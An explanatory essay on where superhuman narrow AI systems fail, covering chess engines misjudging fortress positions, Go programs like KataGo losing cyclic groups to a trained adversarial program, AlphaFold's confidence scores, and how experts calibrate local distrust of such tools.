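# Learning where superhuman systems fail: chess engines, Go programs and AlphaFold

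## Why a high average can hide a region of failure

Chess engines, Go programs and AlphaFold each do one narrow intellectual task better than any person. Chess engines and Go programs choose moves and estimate who is winning. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind developed, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. All of them still fail in particular kinds of case. Leading chess engines give a winning score to some *fortresses*, positions that the side with less material can hold for a draw because the other side cannot break in. Strong Go programs have lost large *cyclic groups*, connected sets of stones that form a closed loop around other stones, to opponents they would normally beat easily. AlphaFold returns wrong structures for some proteins, and pLDDT, its confidence score for each amino acid, flags many of these errors but not all. Grandmasters, Go professionals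 and structural biologists use these tools daily, and they have had to learn where to doubt them while still relying on them elsewhere.

### What the averages measure

Chess players measure strength with the Elo system. If two players' ratings differ by *d* points, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts one point and a draw half a point. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts Magnus Carlsen first on the December list of FIDE, the international chess federation, at 2804. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind, so Carlsen's expected score against either is about 52%. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), a rating list based on more than two million games between programs, gave the free engine Stockfish 18 a rating of 3612 in February, plus or minus 11, after 2,800 games.

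Stockfish is rated 808 rating points above Carlsen, which predicts that it would score about 99 points from a hundred games against him. That prediction is too precise because FIDE rates people who play people, CEGT rates programs that play programs, and the zero point of each scale is arbitrary. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists the same Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting pieces and at 3829 in another. Nobody doubts that Stockfish is stronger than Carlsen, though, and engines are still improving. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 rating points for version 19 over version 18.

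In Go, the best-known evidence comes from matches. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals of his generation, four games to one in March 2016. The following year, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee.

Nobody can work out a protein's shape by thought to within the width of an atom, so we judge AlphaFold against structures that experimenters determine in the laboratory. These structures serve as *ground truth*, the correct answer established independently of the tool, although they contain small errors. Every two years, the CASP contest gives predictors the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to the experimental one.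 The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment.

All these figures pool many cases and weight each kind by how often it comes up. An engine that misjudges one type of drawn position pays for it only in the few games where that type arises, and those games barely move a rating that rests on thousands of others. Suppose a region makes up a share *s* of all cases, and a tool is right in a share *a* of the cases inside it and a share *b* of the cases outside. Its overall accuracy is

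A = s·a + (1 − s)·b.

A high average accuracy A limits only the product s(1 − a), where s is the region's share of cases and a is the accuracy within it. This product cannot exceed 1 − A, so a tool that is 99% accurate can be wrong every time in a region that covers 1% of cases, or half the time in a region that covers 2%.

### Error boundaries and failure regions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) makes this precise for a person who receives a tool's recommendation and then makes the final decision, such as a doctor who consults a program that predicts whether a patient will soon return to hospital. The *error boundary* of the tool *h* is a function *f* that takes each case *x* and the tool's answer *h(x)*, and returns "true" if the answer is right and "false" if it is wrong. The tool's decision boundary, by contrast, separates patients predicted to return from those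 predicted not to.

A *failure region* is a describable set of cases in which a tool errs far more often than it does overall. Bansal and colleagues imagine a program that errs for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who knows this can act on it. If the same number of errors were spread across patients with nothing in common, the program's accuracy would be the same, but knowing that it makes errors would not help the doctor.

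Users have a *mental model of errors*, a belief about which cases the tool gets wrong, but they never see the error boundary itself. Bansal and colleagues write this belief as a second function that depends only on the features of a case that the person can see, which may differ from the features the tool uses. A doctor may know that a patient skips medication, which the records omit, while the program may have recent test results that the doctor has not read. Errors that follow a sharp rule in the tool's features can then look partly random to the person, because the tool succeeds in one case and fails in another that seems the same. The useful quantity for a decision is therefore usually the tool's *local accuracy*, the probability that it is right in cases that look to the user like the present one.

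*Local distrust* means doubting a tool inside its failure regions while relying on it elsewhere. A user who misjudges where those regions are can accept a wrong answer or discard a right one.

### When to override

To *override* a tool is to set aside its answer and use one's own judgement or another check. Let G be the gain from accepting a right answer and L the loss from accepting a wrong one, and let an override bring neither gain nor loss. If the tool's local accuracy is *p*, accepting its answer yields on average pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when

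p > L/(G + L).

With equal stakes the threshold is 50%. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, it is 99%. In the game Bansal and colleagues used to study how people learn error boundaries, players earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for overriding the tool, so the threshold was 80%. If the tool is right only 30% of the time on some kind of case, a player loses an average of 10 cents each time they accept its recommendation there, however accurate it is overall.

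Real overrides are seldom neutral, because the person's own judgement may be right or wrong. If an override is worth V on average, the threshold becomes (L + V)/(G + L). When the person's answer carries the same stakes as the tool's and is right with probability *q*, V = qG − (1 − q)L and the threshold reduces to *q*. The better choice is then whichever of the two is more often right in cases like this one.

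For example, a tool could be right in 99% of 10,000 cases but only 30% of the time in a region of 100 of them. It would make 70 errors in that region and 30 in the other 9,900 cases. The expert who uses it might be right 85% of the time everywhere.

| What the expert does | Cases overridden | Errors in 10,000 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the tool's answer | 0 | 100 | 1.00% |
| Overrides inside the region only | 100 | 45 | 0.45% |
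| Recognises half the region and overrides there | 50 | about 73 | 0.73% |
| Overrides a tenth of all cases, the region included | 1,000 | about 177 | 1.8% |
| Overrides everything | 10,000 | 1,500 | 15% |

An expert who is much weaker than the tool can thus more than halve its errors by overriding it in the right place. Overriding it throughout the region removes 55 errors, since the expert makes 15 there and the tool makes 70. Outside the region the tool errs in about 0.3% of cases and the expert in 15%, so each override there adds about 0.147 errors on average. About 374 such overrides, or 3.7 for each case in the region, cancel the gain. An expert who makes more than that does worse than one who always accepts the tool's answer.

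The example generously assumes that the expert is as accurate inside the region as outside it. Cases that are hard for a tool are often hard for people too. If the expert were right in only a quarter of the cases in the region, the tool, at 30%, would still be more accurate there, and it would make more sense to override it based on another check, such as a laboratory experiment or a different program.

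### Trust in a tool and trust in a case

Engineers and psychologists met the same problem earlier with autopilots and factory controllers. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. Reliance can fail through misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. It can also fail through disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

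Lee and See use three properties to describe how well a person's trust fits a tool. *Calibration* is the match between trust and what the tool can do. Trust is called overtrust when it exceeds the tool's capability and distrust when it falls short. *Resolution* is how finely trust separates levels of capability. It is poor when a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to particular parts of the tool or moments in its use. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode according to its own record. With high temporal specificity, trust follows changes in capability across situations or over time.

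In the worked example, someone who trusts the tool 99% in every case is perfectly calibrated to the tool as a whole but accepts all 70 wrong answers in the region. That person's trust lacks resolution and specificity because it stays at 99% where the tool's accuracy drops to 30%. Local distrust needs both. A chess player with local distrust accepts an engine's evaluation of a tactical exchange at once but checks its evaluation of a blocked position by hand.

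People who readily trust automation can still learn where it fails. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances, but a single unexpected result doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

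People also need grounds for trusting a tool more in some cases than in others. The grounds in Lee and See include performance, which is the tool's record of success and failure, and process, which is how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation. A record takes many cases to build up, and failures inside a small region add to it slowly. Knowing something about the process can help a user decide where to look for failures first.

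### How the programs reach their answers

A chess engine combines an evaluation with a search. The *evaluation* is a numerical estimate of who is winning and by how much, usually in pawns, with positive numbers in White's favour. Stockfish computes it from the position alone with a neural network, a large formula whose many parameters developers tune on examples. The *search* works through possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those and so on. It evaluates the positions at the ends of these lines and carries the numbers back, assuming that each side picks its best option. Suppose White has two moves. Black's replies to the first lead to +0.5 or +3.0, and the replies to the second lead to +1.0 or +1.2. Black would answer the first move with the +0.5 reply and the second with the +1.0 reply, so the search selects the second move and scores the position at +1.0.

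Search corrects many evaluation errors. If the network's evaluation doesn't account for the coming loss of a queen, a slightly deeper search reaches a position where the queen is gone, and the score changes. But search can't correct an error shared by every position it reaches. In a drawn fortress, one side may stay a rook ahead for forty moves, and the evaluation can count that rook as a winning advantage in every position.

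Errors can also pass from one program to another. The Stockfish team says it trained version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from a different engine, Leela. If Leela's network misjudges a type of position, Stockfish's training data may therefore contain wrong scores for it. The team says that dropping a second, smaller network also improved version 19's play in positions where that network had underperformed. That weakness was mild and also limited to certain positions, and the developers could remove it because they knew which part of the engine caused it.

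Go programs search differently, because a board of 361 points offers too many moves to work through them all. For each position a neural network gives an estimate of the chance of winning and a prior probability for each move, which reflects how promising the move looks before any search. The search then extends its tree one position at a time, and each position examined counts as one of the program's *visits*. In the scheme that AlphaGo Zero introduced, and which later programs adapted, the search always follows the move *a* with the highest value of

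Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average winning chance the search has found so far after move a, P(a) is the move's prior probability, n(a) is the number of visits it has received, N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours moves that look promising but have been examined little, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. When the search ends, the program normally plays the move with the most visits. More visits generally make the program play better, but a move with a very small prior may receive none for a long time, even if it refutes the program's plan.

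The networks in these Go programs learn mainly through *self-play*, in which a program plays against copies of itself. After each large batch of games, the developers train the network to predict the winners and the moves that the search favored, and the improved network plays the next batch. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and needed no human games. Self-play supplies almost unlimited data, but only on positions that such games reach. If both copies misjudge the same kind of position, neither exploits the other's mistake, and the results do little to correct it. This is one way a program far stronger than any person can remain weak at defending cyclic groups.

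AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, the order of the amino acids (called residues) in its chain, without an opponent or a search of this kind. It collects the sequences of related proteins from databases and aligns them. Two residues that tend to change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein, and the network uses such patterns, along with any known structures of similar proteins, to work out the fold. It learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. It outputs a position for each non-hydrogen atom and two confidence measures. pLDDT rates confidence in the local structure around each residue from 0 to 100, and predicted aligned error (PAE) estimates the error in the position of one part of the structure relative to another. Predictions tend to be less accurate for proteins with few known relatives,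 because their alignments contain few sequences.

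## Fortress positions in chess: draws that engines score as wins

A fortress usually depends on a few squares that the stronger side can never control. The thread *Stockfish endgame evaluation problem* on the computer-chess forum TalkChess gives a small example. White has a king on e4, a bishop on c2 and pawns on f7 and g6. Black has a king on f8 and a pawn on g7. (Letters name the columns from White's left, and numbers name the rows from White's side.) A bishop is worth about three pawns, so White is about four pawns ahead, but the game is a draw.

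Black's king steps back and forth between f8 and e7. White's bishop moves only on light squares, and f8, e7 and g7 are all dark, so it can never attack the king there or the pawn on g7. White's king can't reach the pawn either, because the pawn guards f6 and h6, the squares the king would have to cross. If White's king goes to e6 while Black's king is on f8, Black has no legal move and is not in check, so the game is drawn by stalemate. If White promotes the f-pawn to a queen on f8, Black's king takes it and then shuffles between f8, g8 and h8.

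One contributor to the thread counted fewer than 20,000 relevant positions and thought a program should be able to work out that White cannot force any others. Another wrote that people spot this kind of fortress easily but computers do not. Endgame tablebases are databases that hold the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, including kings. This position has six, so an engine connected to a tablebase immediately scores it as a draw. Most fortresses that matter in play have more pieces, so the engine has to rely on its evaluation and search alone.

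### Why the score stays high

White is still four pawns ahead at the end of every sensible line, so searching further does not correct the winning score.

The game finally ends under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Just after a pawn move, that draw is 100 half-moves (single turns) away. In the Lichess forum thread *is this winning or a draw for white*, a user reports that Stockfish on a phone reached a nominal depth of 53 after a billion positions. At that depth, each side would have to shuffle its pieces for about 24 moves before the search could reach the draw.

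Even then, the score can stay high, because the search keeps the best result available to the stronger side, and a single line that stops short of the draw is enough. Any spare pawn move creates such a line by resetting the fifty-move count to zero.

More search does correct a different kind of error, in which the decisive event lies very deep. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, tested Stockfish 14 and Leela Chess Zero on Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous endgame composition in which White can force checkmate in 30 half-moves. According to a preprint of the same work, *Chess AI* (2021), Stockfish at first put Black ahead by 2.84 pawns. It found the winning move only at a nominal depth of 37 or more, because its rules for concentrating on promising moves had delayed the discovery. Stockfish still did better than Leela. Because the line ended in checkmate, a long enough search was bound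 to reach it.

The mathematician Roger Penrose composed an extreme fortress in which White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and several pawns. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind the pawns, and the bishops all move on dark squares, so White draws by keeping the king on light ones. Copeland, in *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand*, writes that people easily see that neither side can make progress, while engines give Black a winning score because of the extra pieces.

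Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura used this weakness to win a three-minute game against Rybka, the leading engine in 2008. As Copeland describes it, Nakamura locked the position until neither side could make progress, then twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. Rybka's rooks had nowhere to go, but they still counted in its evaluation. When the fifty-move draw came near, Rybka sacrificed a pawn to avoid it, and that mistake let Nakamura win. An engine that misjudges a fortress can therefore lose a game it could have drawn.

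### Game 189

Stockfish made a similar misjudgement against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, in game 189 of the 23rd Computer Chess Championship rapid event. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), who trained the network Leela used in the game, report in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that Leela built a fortress from a lost position and drew.

In one position from that game, Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and gave a score of +7. Its score then stayed above +3 for over 100 moves. Since version 15.1, Stockfish has based a score of +1 on the likelihood of winning rather than on a count of pawns. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that +3 means a winning chance of more than 99%.

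They also gave the position to their largest network, which has 243 million parameters and is somewhat bigger than the one that played the game. Without any search, it estimated a 76.3% chance of a draw, 21.5% of a loss and 2.2% of a win. It assigned 92.8% of its move probability to Kg7, the only move that draws.

The network's design is a plausible reason. Stockfish uses a small, fast network so that it can examine enormous numbers of positions. Monroe and Chalmers used a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which can directly use information from every other square when processing each one. This may help because whether a fortress holds often depends on pieces at opposite ends of the board. Leela's networks also estimate win, draw and loss separately, so their output can show that a position is probably drawn even when one side is far ahead in material, which a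 single score cannot do.

However, this is one position that the network's own developers picked to illustrate its strengths. It shows that a network can recognise a fortress without search, but not how often Leela does so. Even here, the network's estimated chance of a loss was above one in five.

### Whether self-taught programs do better

Some players say that Leela does no better than Stockfish on such positions, and older tests partly support them. In 2021, grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson collected fortresses, made variants by adding or removing pieces, and ran several Leela networks on them. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah et al., 2023) summarises his results. After a million simulations (roughly, visits) per position, the best network still failed on some positions. Often the search had hardly explored the right move. In other cases Leela found the move but evaluated the position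 wrongly.

Zahavy and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran a larger experiment with AlphaZero. They gathered two sets of positions that trick modern engines. The Challenge set had 15 puzzles, and the program had to find every step of each one. The Penrose set had 53 positions, including fortresses and Penrose's composition. They then trained versions of AlphaZero in different ways and let each run a million simulations per position.

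| Training | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Self-play games that could also start from the puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| The same, with three changes that widened exploration | 94.11% | 100% |
| Puzzle starts from part of the Penrose set, test on the rest | not tested | 88.24% |
| Puzzle starts from one Penrose position, test on another | not tested | 11.76% |

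The researchers supplied only the starting positions, not the solutions. AlphaZero could therefore learn to play and evaluate fortresses by trial and error when it started from them, but ordinary self-play seldom reaches them. Practice on some fortresses also helped with similar ones, but practice on a single Penrose position helped little with a different one. All five rows come from a short training run, and the resulting program was markedly weaker than the full AlphaZero, so the 3.64% probably understates what the full program could do.

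In Penrose's own position, White draws by moving the king to a light square and loses otherwise. The ordinary version of the program predicted a win before search and a loss after it, and its prior probabilities were about the same for every legal move. The version trained on the puzzles got the position right both before and after search.

Zahavy and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't require training on puzzles. They trained a team of players within one network and rewarded all but one of them for reaching positions unlike those of their teammates. In the short training run, the team solved about 10 percentage points more of the Penrose set than its strongest member if a puzzle counted as solved whenever any member solved it. That scoring requires knowing the answer in advance. When the researchers chose a member from its search statistics alone, the gain shrank to about 3 points,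 and in a longer run with 100 million simulations it disappeared. Some members had the right answer, but their search statistics did not reliably identify them.

### Endgames with known answers

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) of the University of Alberta tested Leela on all non-trivial endings with three or four pieces, rather than on hand-picked puzzles. Tablebases have solved these endings, so the researchers could count a mistake whenever Leela's move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

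In the ending of king and pawn against king and pawn, Leela's strong network without search erred in 20,884 of about 4.7 million positions, or 0.44%. With 400 simulations, it erred in 423. The network erred more often in small groups of positions. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws, and without search the network chose a losing move in 2.01% of them, while it erred in 0.15% of the won positions. With 1,600 simulations, its error rate in the draws fell to about 0.001%.

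Haque and colleagues also grouped the queen-against-rook positions by the number of moves to checkmate. Without search, the network erred more often in smaller groups, which fits the idea that networks are weakest on positions that are rare in their training data. But the group sizes are counts from the tablebase. The researchers did not count how often each group occurs in Leela's training games, leaving that to later work. Search removed every error in positions close to checkmate but left a few in positions far from it. In one position, search ranked a drawing king move above two winning moves until about 12,000 simulations.

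*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, compares the two engines on 17 endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela erred in 1.32% and 1.07%. Leela's advantage in draws depended on the pieces. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, Leela erred in 3.55% of draws and Stockfish in 7.5%, but with a queen and rook against a pawn, Leela erred in 3.44% and Stockfish in 0.54%. Searching only 400 positions removed most of the mistakes in the four-piece endings the researchers retested and narrowed the gap between the engines. The researchers had set both engines to a rating of 2850, hundreds of points below Stockfish's full strength, so the figures are a poor guide to either engine at its best.

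Later, the Alberta group sampled 1% of the more than 200 million positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that draws in this endgame were much harder for Leela to play than wins, and concludes that programs of this type still fall short of perfect play.

These results bear only indirectly on fortresses, because the Alberta researchers judged the engines' moves and not their scores. An engine that scores a fortress +7 and shuffles its rook makes no mistake by their count, since the result stays a draw, but a person who trusts the +7 and plays for a win is badly misled. An engine can therefore have a low error rate in solved endings and still evaluate fortresses very wrongly.

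### Why the flaw persisted

Stockfish's developers accept or reject changes by playing the changed engine against the current one. A statistical test compares two hypotheses, for instance that the change gains 0.5 points on the project's scale and that it gains 3.5. The test statistic, updated as games come in, is the natural logarithm of the probability of the results under the higher figure divided by their probability under the lower one. The change passes if this reaches 2.94, the logarithm of 19, which corresponds to a 5% risk of error, and fails if it reaches −2.94.

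Such a test barely detects improvements in rare positions. A patch that saved half a point in one game out of a thousand would add about 0.35 rating points. A wrong evaluation changes the result only when an engine enters a fortress despite having a real win elsewhere, or when a losing engine misses the chance to build one. Self-play makes the gain even smaller, because two copies with the same blind spot seldom exploit either mistake.

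Some fortress patches have nevertheless passed testing. Next Chess Move's *Detect fortresses a little bit quicker* records one from a period when Stockfish had two evaluations, a neural network and a faster handwritten formula. Stockfish used the formula whenever the material balance looked decisive. A decisive material balance is misleading in a fortress, and the developer describes the formula as "just bad" in some fortresses. In lines where the pieces only shuffled, Stockfish already switched back to the network, but slowly. The patch made it switch sooner so that the search would spend less time in fortresses and more on the critical lines.

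In quick games the patched engine won 3,908, lost 3,720 and drew 40,244. In slower games it won 2,326, lost 2,143 and drew 69,147. The gain was about one rating point, and the developers needed more than 120,000 games to establish it. They accepted the patch because it made the search more efficient. The tests did not measure whether it made the scores of fortress positions more accurate.

Stockfish's developers can also accept a change that doesn't clearly weaken the engine, even if it doesn't strengthen it. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200109-1848* (2020) describes a patch that made Stockfish more careful as the fifty-move limit approached. Its author expected it to miss some cases but to work reasonably well "while not losing too much Elo". The patched engine lost 375 more quick games than it won, out of 274,452, and the developers accepted it because the test checked only whether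 it was clearly weaker. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025) shows them using the same kind of test for a fix to searches that got stuck. A fix for fortresses could enter Stockfish this way if it barely slowed the engine. This is difficult because extra code slows the engine in every position, and almost none of those positions are fortresses.

Developers who drop that constraint can deal with the problem directly. Joseph Ellis built Crystal, a Stockfish derivative designed to solve difficult positions, which includes code to detect fortresses.

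Engines have a similar weakness with long forced checkmates. In September 2026, Uski's *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11* gave three versions of Stockfish 600 such positions, with ten seconds for each. The old version 11 solved 288, version 18 solved 268 and version 19 solved 243, while the specialised engine Huntsman solved 443. This is one user's test on one computer, but it shows that an engine can gain hundreds of rating points and get no better, or even worse, at a particular kind of problem.

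### The engines of 2025 and 2026

Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, addresses fortresses with a technique called correction history. If positions of a certain kind keep scoring lower after a search than the network first estimated, the engine lowers its estimate for similar positions. Once part of the search has reached a draw by the fifty-move rule, the engine can therefore lower its evaluation of lines that have not reached it yet. The developers say that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", but they give no figures, and better evaluations may still be wrong.

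The September 2026 announcement of Stockfish 19 does not mention fortresses, but one change in the release may help with them. Version 16.1 had dropped Stockfish's handwritten formula and added a small second network to quickly judge positions that looked easily decided, as fortresses can. Stockfish 19 no longer has that network. If the Leela network that produces Stockfish's training scores judges fortresses more accurately, Stockfish's own judgement of them should improve somewhat too.

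The evidence for Leela's handling of fortresses still comes from positions that Monroe and Chalmers selected in 2024. None of these developers has published a fortress test comparing the current versions of both engines. A player in late 2026 can reasonably expect fewer false wins than in 2020, but has no measured error rate to go by.

### How players recognise and test a fortress

According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of results in classical chess, engines were already far stronger than people before Stockfish 12 appeared in September 2020, but players still sometimes questioned their evaluations, particularly in closed or strategic positions.

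The first signs of a fortress are pawns blocked so that neither side can open a line, and no square through which the stronger side's king and rooks can enter. The extra piece may be trapped, or may be a bishop that moves on the wrong colour. In the Lichess thread on the phone analysis, one player first judged that White should win, then changed his mind. He argued that Black's only weakness was White's distant passed pawn (a pawn with no enemy pawn left to stop it). Black's king and rook could hold it while the bishop guarded the central pawns, and White had no second target.

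A score that stays high without growing is another sign of a fortress. In the same discussion, Stockfish's evaluation was stuck at +1.94 after a billion positions, and a user took this as a 95 to 98% chance of a draw, though he gave no basis for those figures. A contributor to the TalkChess thread *Endgame fortress handling* proposed that programs treat a position as a probable fortress if the score is above three pawns and hasn't risen by half a pawn over the last ten moves. He chose half a pawn because scores drift a little even in a dead position, as pieces shuffle to slightly better squares. For smaller leads, such as a rook against a bishop, he suggested starting at 1.5 pawns and requiring a rise of only 0.2 to 0.3. The rule would need new thresholds for current versions of Stockfish, because their scores no longer measure pawns.

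A flat score means that the search has found no way to make progress, but one may still exist. Copeland gives examples in which many engines shuffle their pieces although a long king march or a well-timed sacrifice wins. One is an endgame breakthrough by Alexei Shirov that, he says, almost any titled player would recognise today but engines would still miss. In those positions, a player who concluded from the flat score that the game was drawn would be wrong, and the engine's "winning" evaluation would be correct even though its search had not found the win.

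The Chess Improver's *A Reminder About The Strengths And Limitations Of Chess Engines* gives a chess teacher's answer to a student who asked why engines show big advantages in endings with a known, foolproof drawing method. It explains that engines mostly search forwards, whereas a person can reason backwards from what a successful breakthrough would have to look like. In the method it describes, the player first rules out making progress by just moving pieces back and forth, then lists the pawn advances and sacrifices that might open the position, and uses the engine, which is reliable at tactics, to calculate each one.

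The most direct check is to play the position out. A contributor to *Funny fortress position*, also on TalkChess, suggested that an engine could test for a fortress by playing against itself at a fixed depth and lowering its evaluation if the game ended in a draw. A player can run the same test. A draw by the fifty-move rule supports the suspicion, especially if the stronger side has tried every pawn advance on the list, since each one resets the count. A loss for the defender is weaker evidence, because the engine playing that side may also fail to recognize the fortress and leave it unnecessarily. It is safer to play the defender's side oneself, keep to the drawing plan and let the engine attack. In the six-piece example above, that means moving the king between f8 and e7 and taking the f-pawn if it advances.

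Strong players disagree about how much to trust the idea of a fortress. Copeland quotes Magnus Carlsen at the 2016 World Championship: "I don't believe in fortresses." People, like engines, can misjudge these positions. Grandmaster Laszlo Hazai once offered his queen to Arshak Petrosian to close the position completely. Petrosian took it and could not win, and Copeland notes that an engine would also capture the queen.

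## Cyclic groups in Go: large groups that programs fail to defend

Strong Go programs can lose a large group of stones that forms a closed loop, even in positions where a beginner might save it. This is the best-documented failure region in Go, and researchers discovered it only when they trained one program to beat another. Chess players, by contrast, knew about fortresses, which engines misjudge, long before there were engines.

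### How a group lives or dies

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, can't be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

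A surrounded group without two eyes can still escape by joining a safe group or by capturing some of the stones around it. When groups on both sides are in danger, the one that runs out of liberties first dies, so players count liberties to work out which it will be. They often leave a doomed group on the board, since capturing it would waste moves.

The enemy stones inside a cyclic group usually have few liberties, so the group's owner can save it by capturing them in time. Go programs often play elsewhere while the opponent closes in from outside.

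*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) annotates a typical game lost by KataGo, David Wu's Go program and the strongest whose code is public. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat any person. White was a program trained only to beat KataGo. This attacker played badly from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%.

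On move 20 the attacker began a small block of stones that was dead by any normal judgement. From move 74 it used those stones in an encirclement. Over the next hundred moves or so, KataGo's stones formed a loop and the attacker slowly surrounded it. Until move 189, one simple move would have saved the loop and won KataGo the game by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move. After move 189 nothing could save the loop, though play went on for another 109 moves.

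When KataGo loses a game by failing to defend a cyclic group, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. This estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the attacker captures the group.

### An attacker trained against a frozen program

A hand-built position helped inspire the project. In one such position, Black wins simply by joining any two of its groups that White threatens to cut apart. KataGo, playing both sides, lost as Black 40% of the time. But no real game would reach that position, and Wang and colleagues wanted mistakes that an opponent could cause with ordinary moves.

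Wang and colleagues trained a new program by *victim-play* instead of self-play. The program played repeatedly against a copy of KataGo that never changed. It learned only from its own moves, and good play helped it only when that play beat this one opponent.

They also changed how the attacking program looks ahead. A Go program normally assumes that its opponent chooses moves the way it does. The attacker's search instead took the opponent's replies from the frozen KataGo network, so it could choose moves that a good player would punish but KataGo would not. This required running KataGo's network on chosen positions, but not seeing its parameters.

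A network that plays at beginner level loses almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so the researchers started the attacker against early, weak versions that did no search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they matched it against a stronger version or gave KataGo more visits, up to 131,072 per move.

The attacker first learned a trick for the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo was using, an area counts for a player only if no enemy stones remain in it. The attacker left stones scattered in KataGo's area. KataGo passed, with an estimated winning chance above 99.5%, and the attacker passed too and won on points. This beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games but stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result and repeated the training,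 and the attacker learned to capture loops instead.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, although Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any person at a little over 128. The attacker won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The researchers also let KataGo search for a billion visits in each of five positions where it had made a losing mistake. It chose a losing move in all five.

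The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games on the online server KGS and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, and a novice beats the attacker. Elo ratings can't represent this circle because they give each player a single number and always favor the player with the higher number.

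Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. An attacker with less training could already beat KataGo without search by surrounding large groups with few liberties, but it won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The trap later became longer. In a sample of games against KataGo at 1,600 visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came on average 6.4 moves before the earliest possible capture. At ten million visits, it came 8.4 moves before, so KataGo had to look further ahead to find the danger.

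### People repeat the attack

Players and developers already knew of narrower weak spots in Go programs. One was the ladder, a zigzag chase across the board whose outcome can depend on a single distant stone. KataGo's network receives an extra input that marks stones a ladder can capture. Another was the Flying Dagger, a long, difficult corner sequence that early versions of KataGo misplayed. Wu corrected this by starting some self-play games from positions in the sequence.

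KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs practised with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its handling of loops before they did. Wu thought programs like KataGo struggle to judge such groups, but that these groups are normally very rare.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned the pattern by studying the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that was the strongest on KGS at the time. He also gave the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. A professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent.

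Pelrine followed the same plan in each game. He placed a small group where the program would surround it, forming a loop. He then surrounded the loop and made its capture certain before the program defended it. Meanwhile, he held enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

By the time the paper appeared at a conference in 2023, other people had used this method to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The attacker did much worse against unfamiliar programs, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search still used KataGo to predict its opponent's replies. But Pelrine beat Leela Zero, playing at 100,000 visits per move, with the same plan he had used on KataGo.

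### Why loops cause trouble

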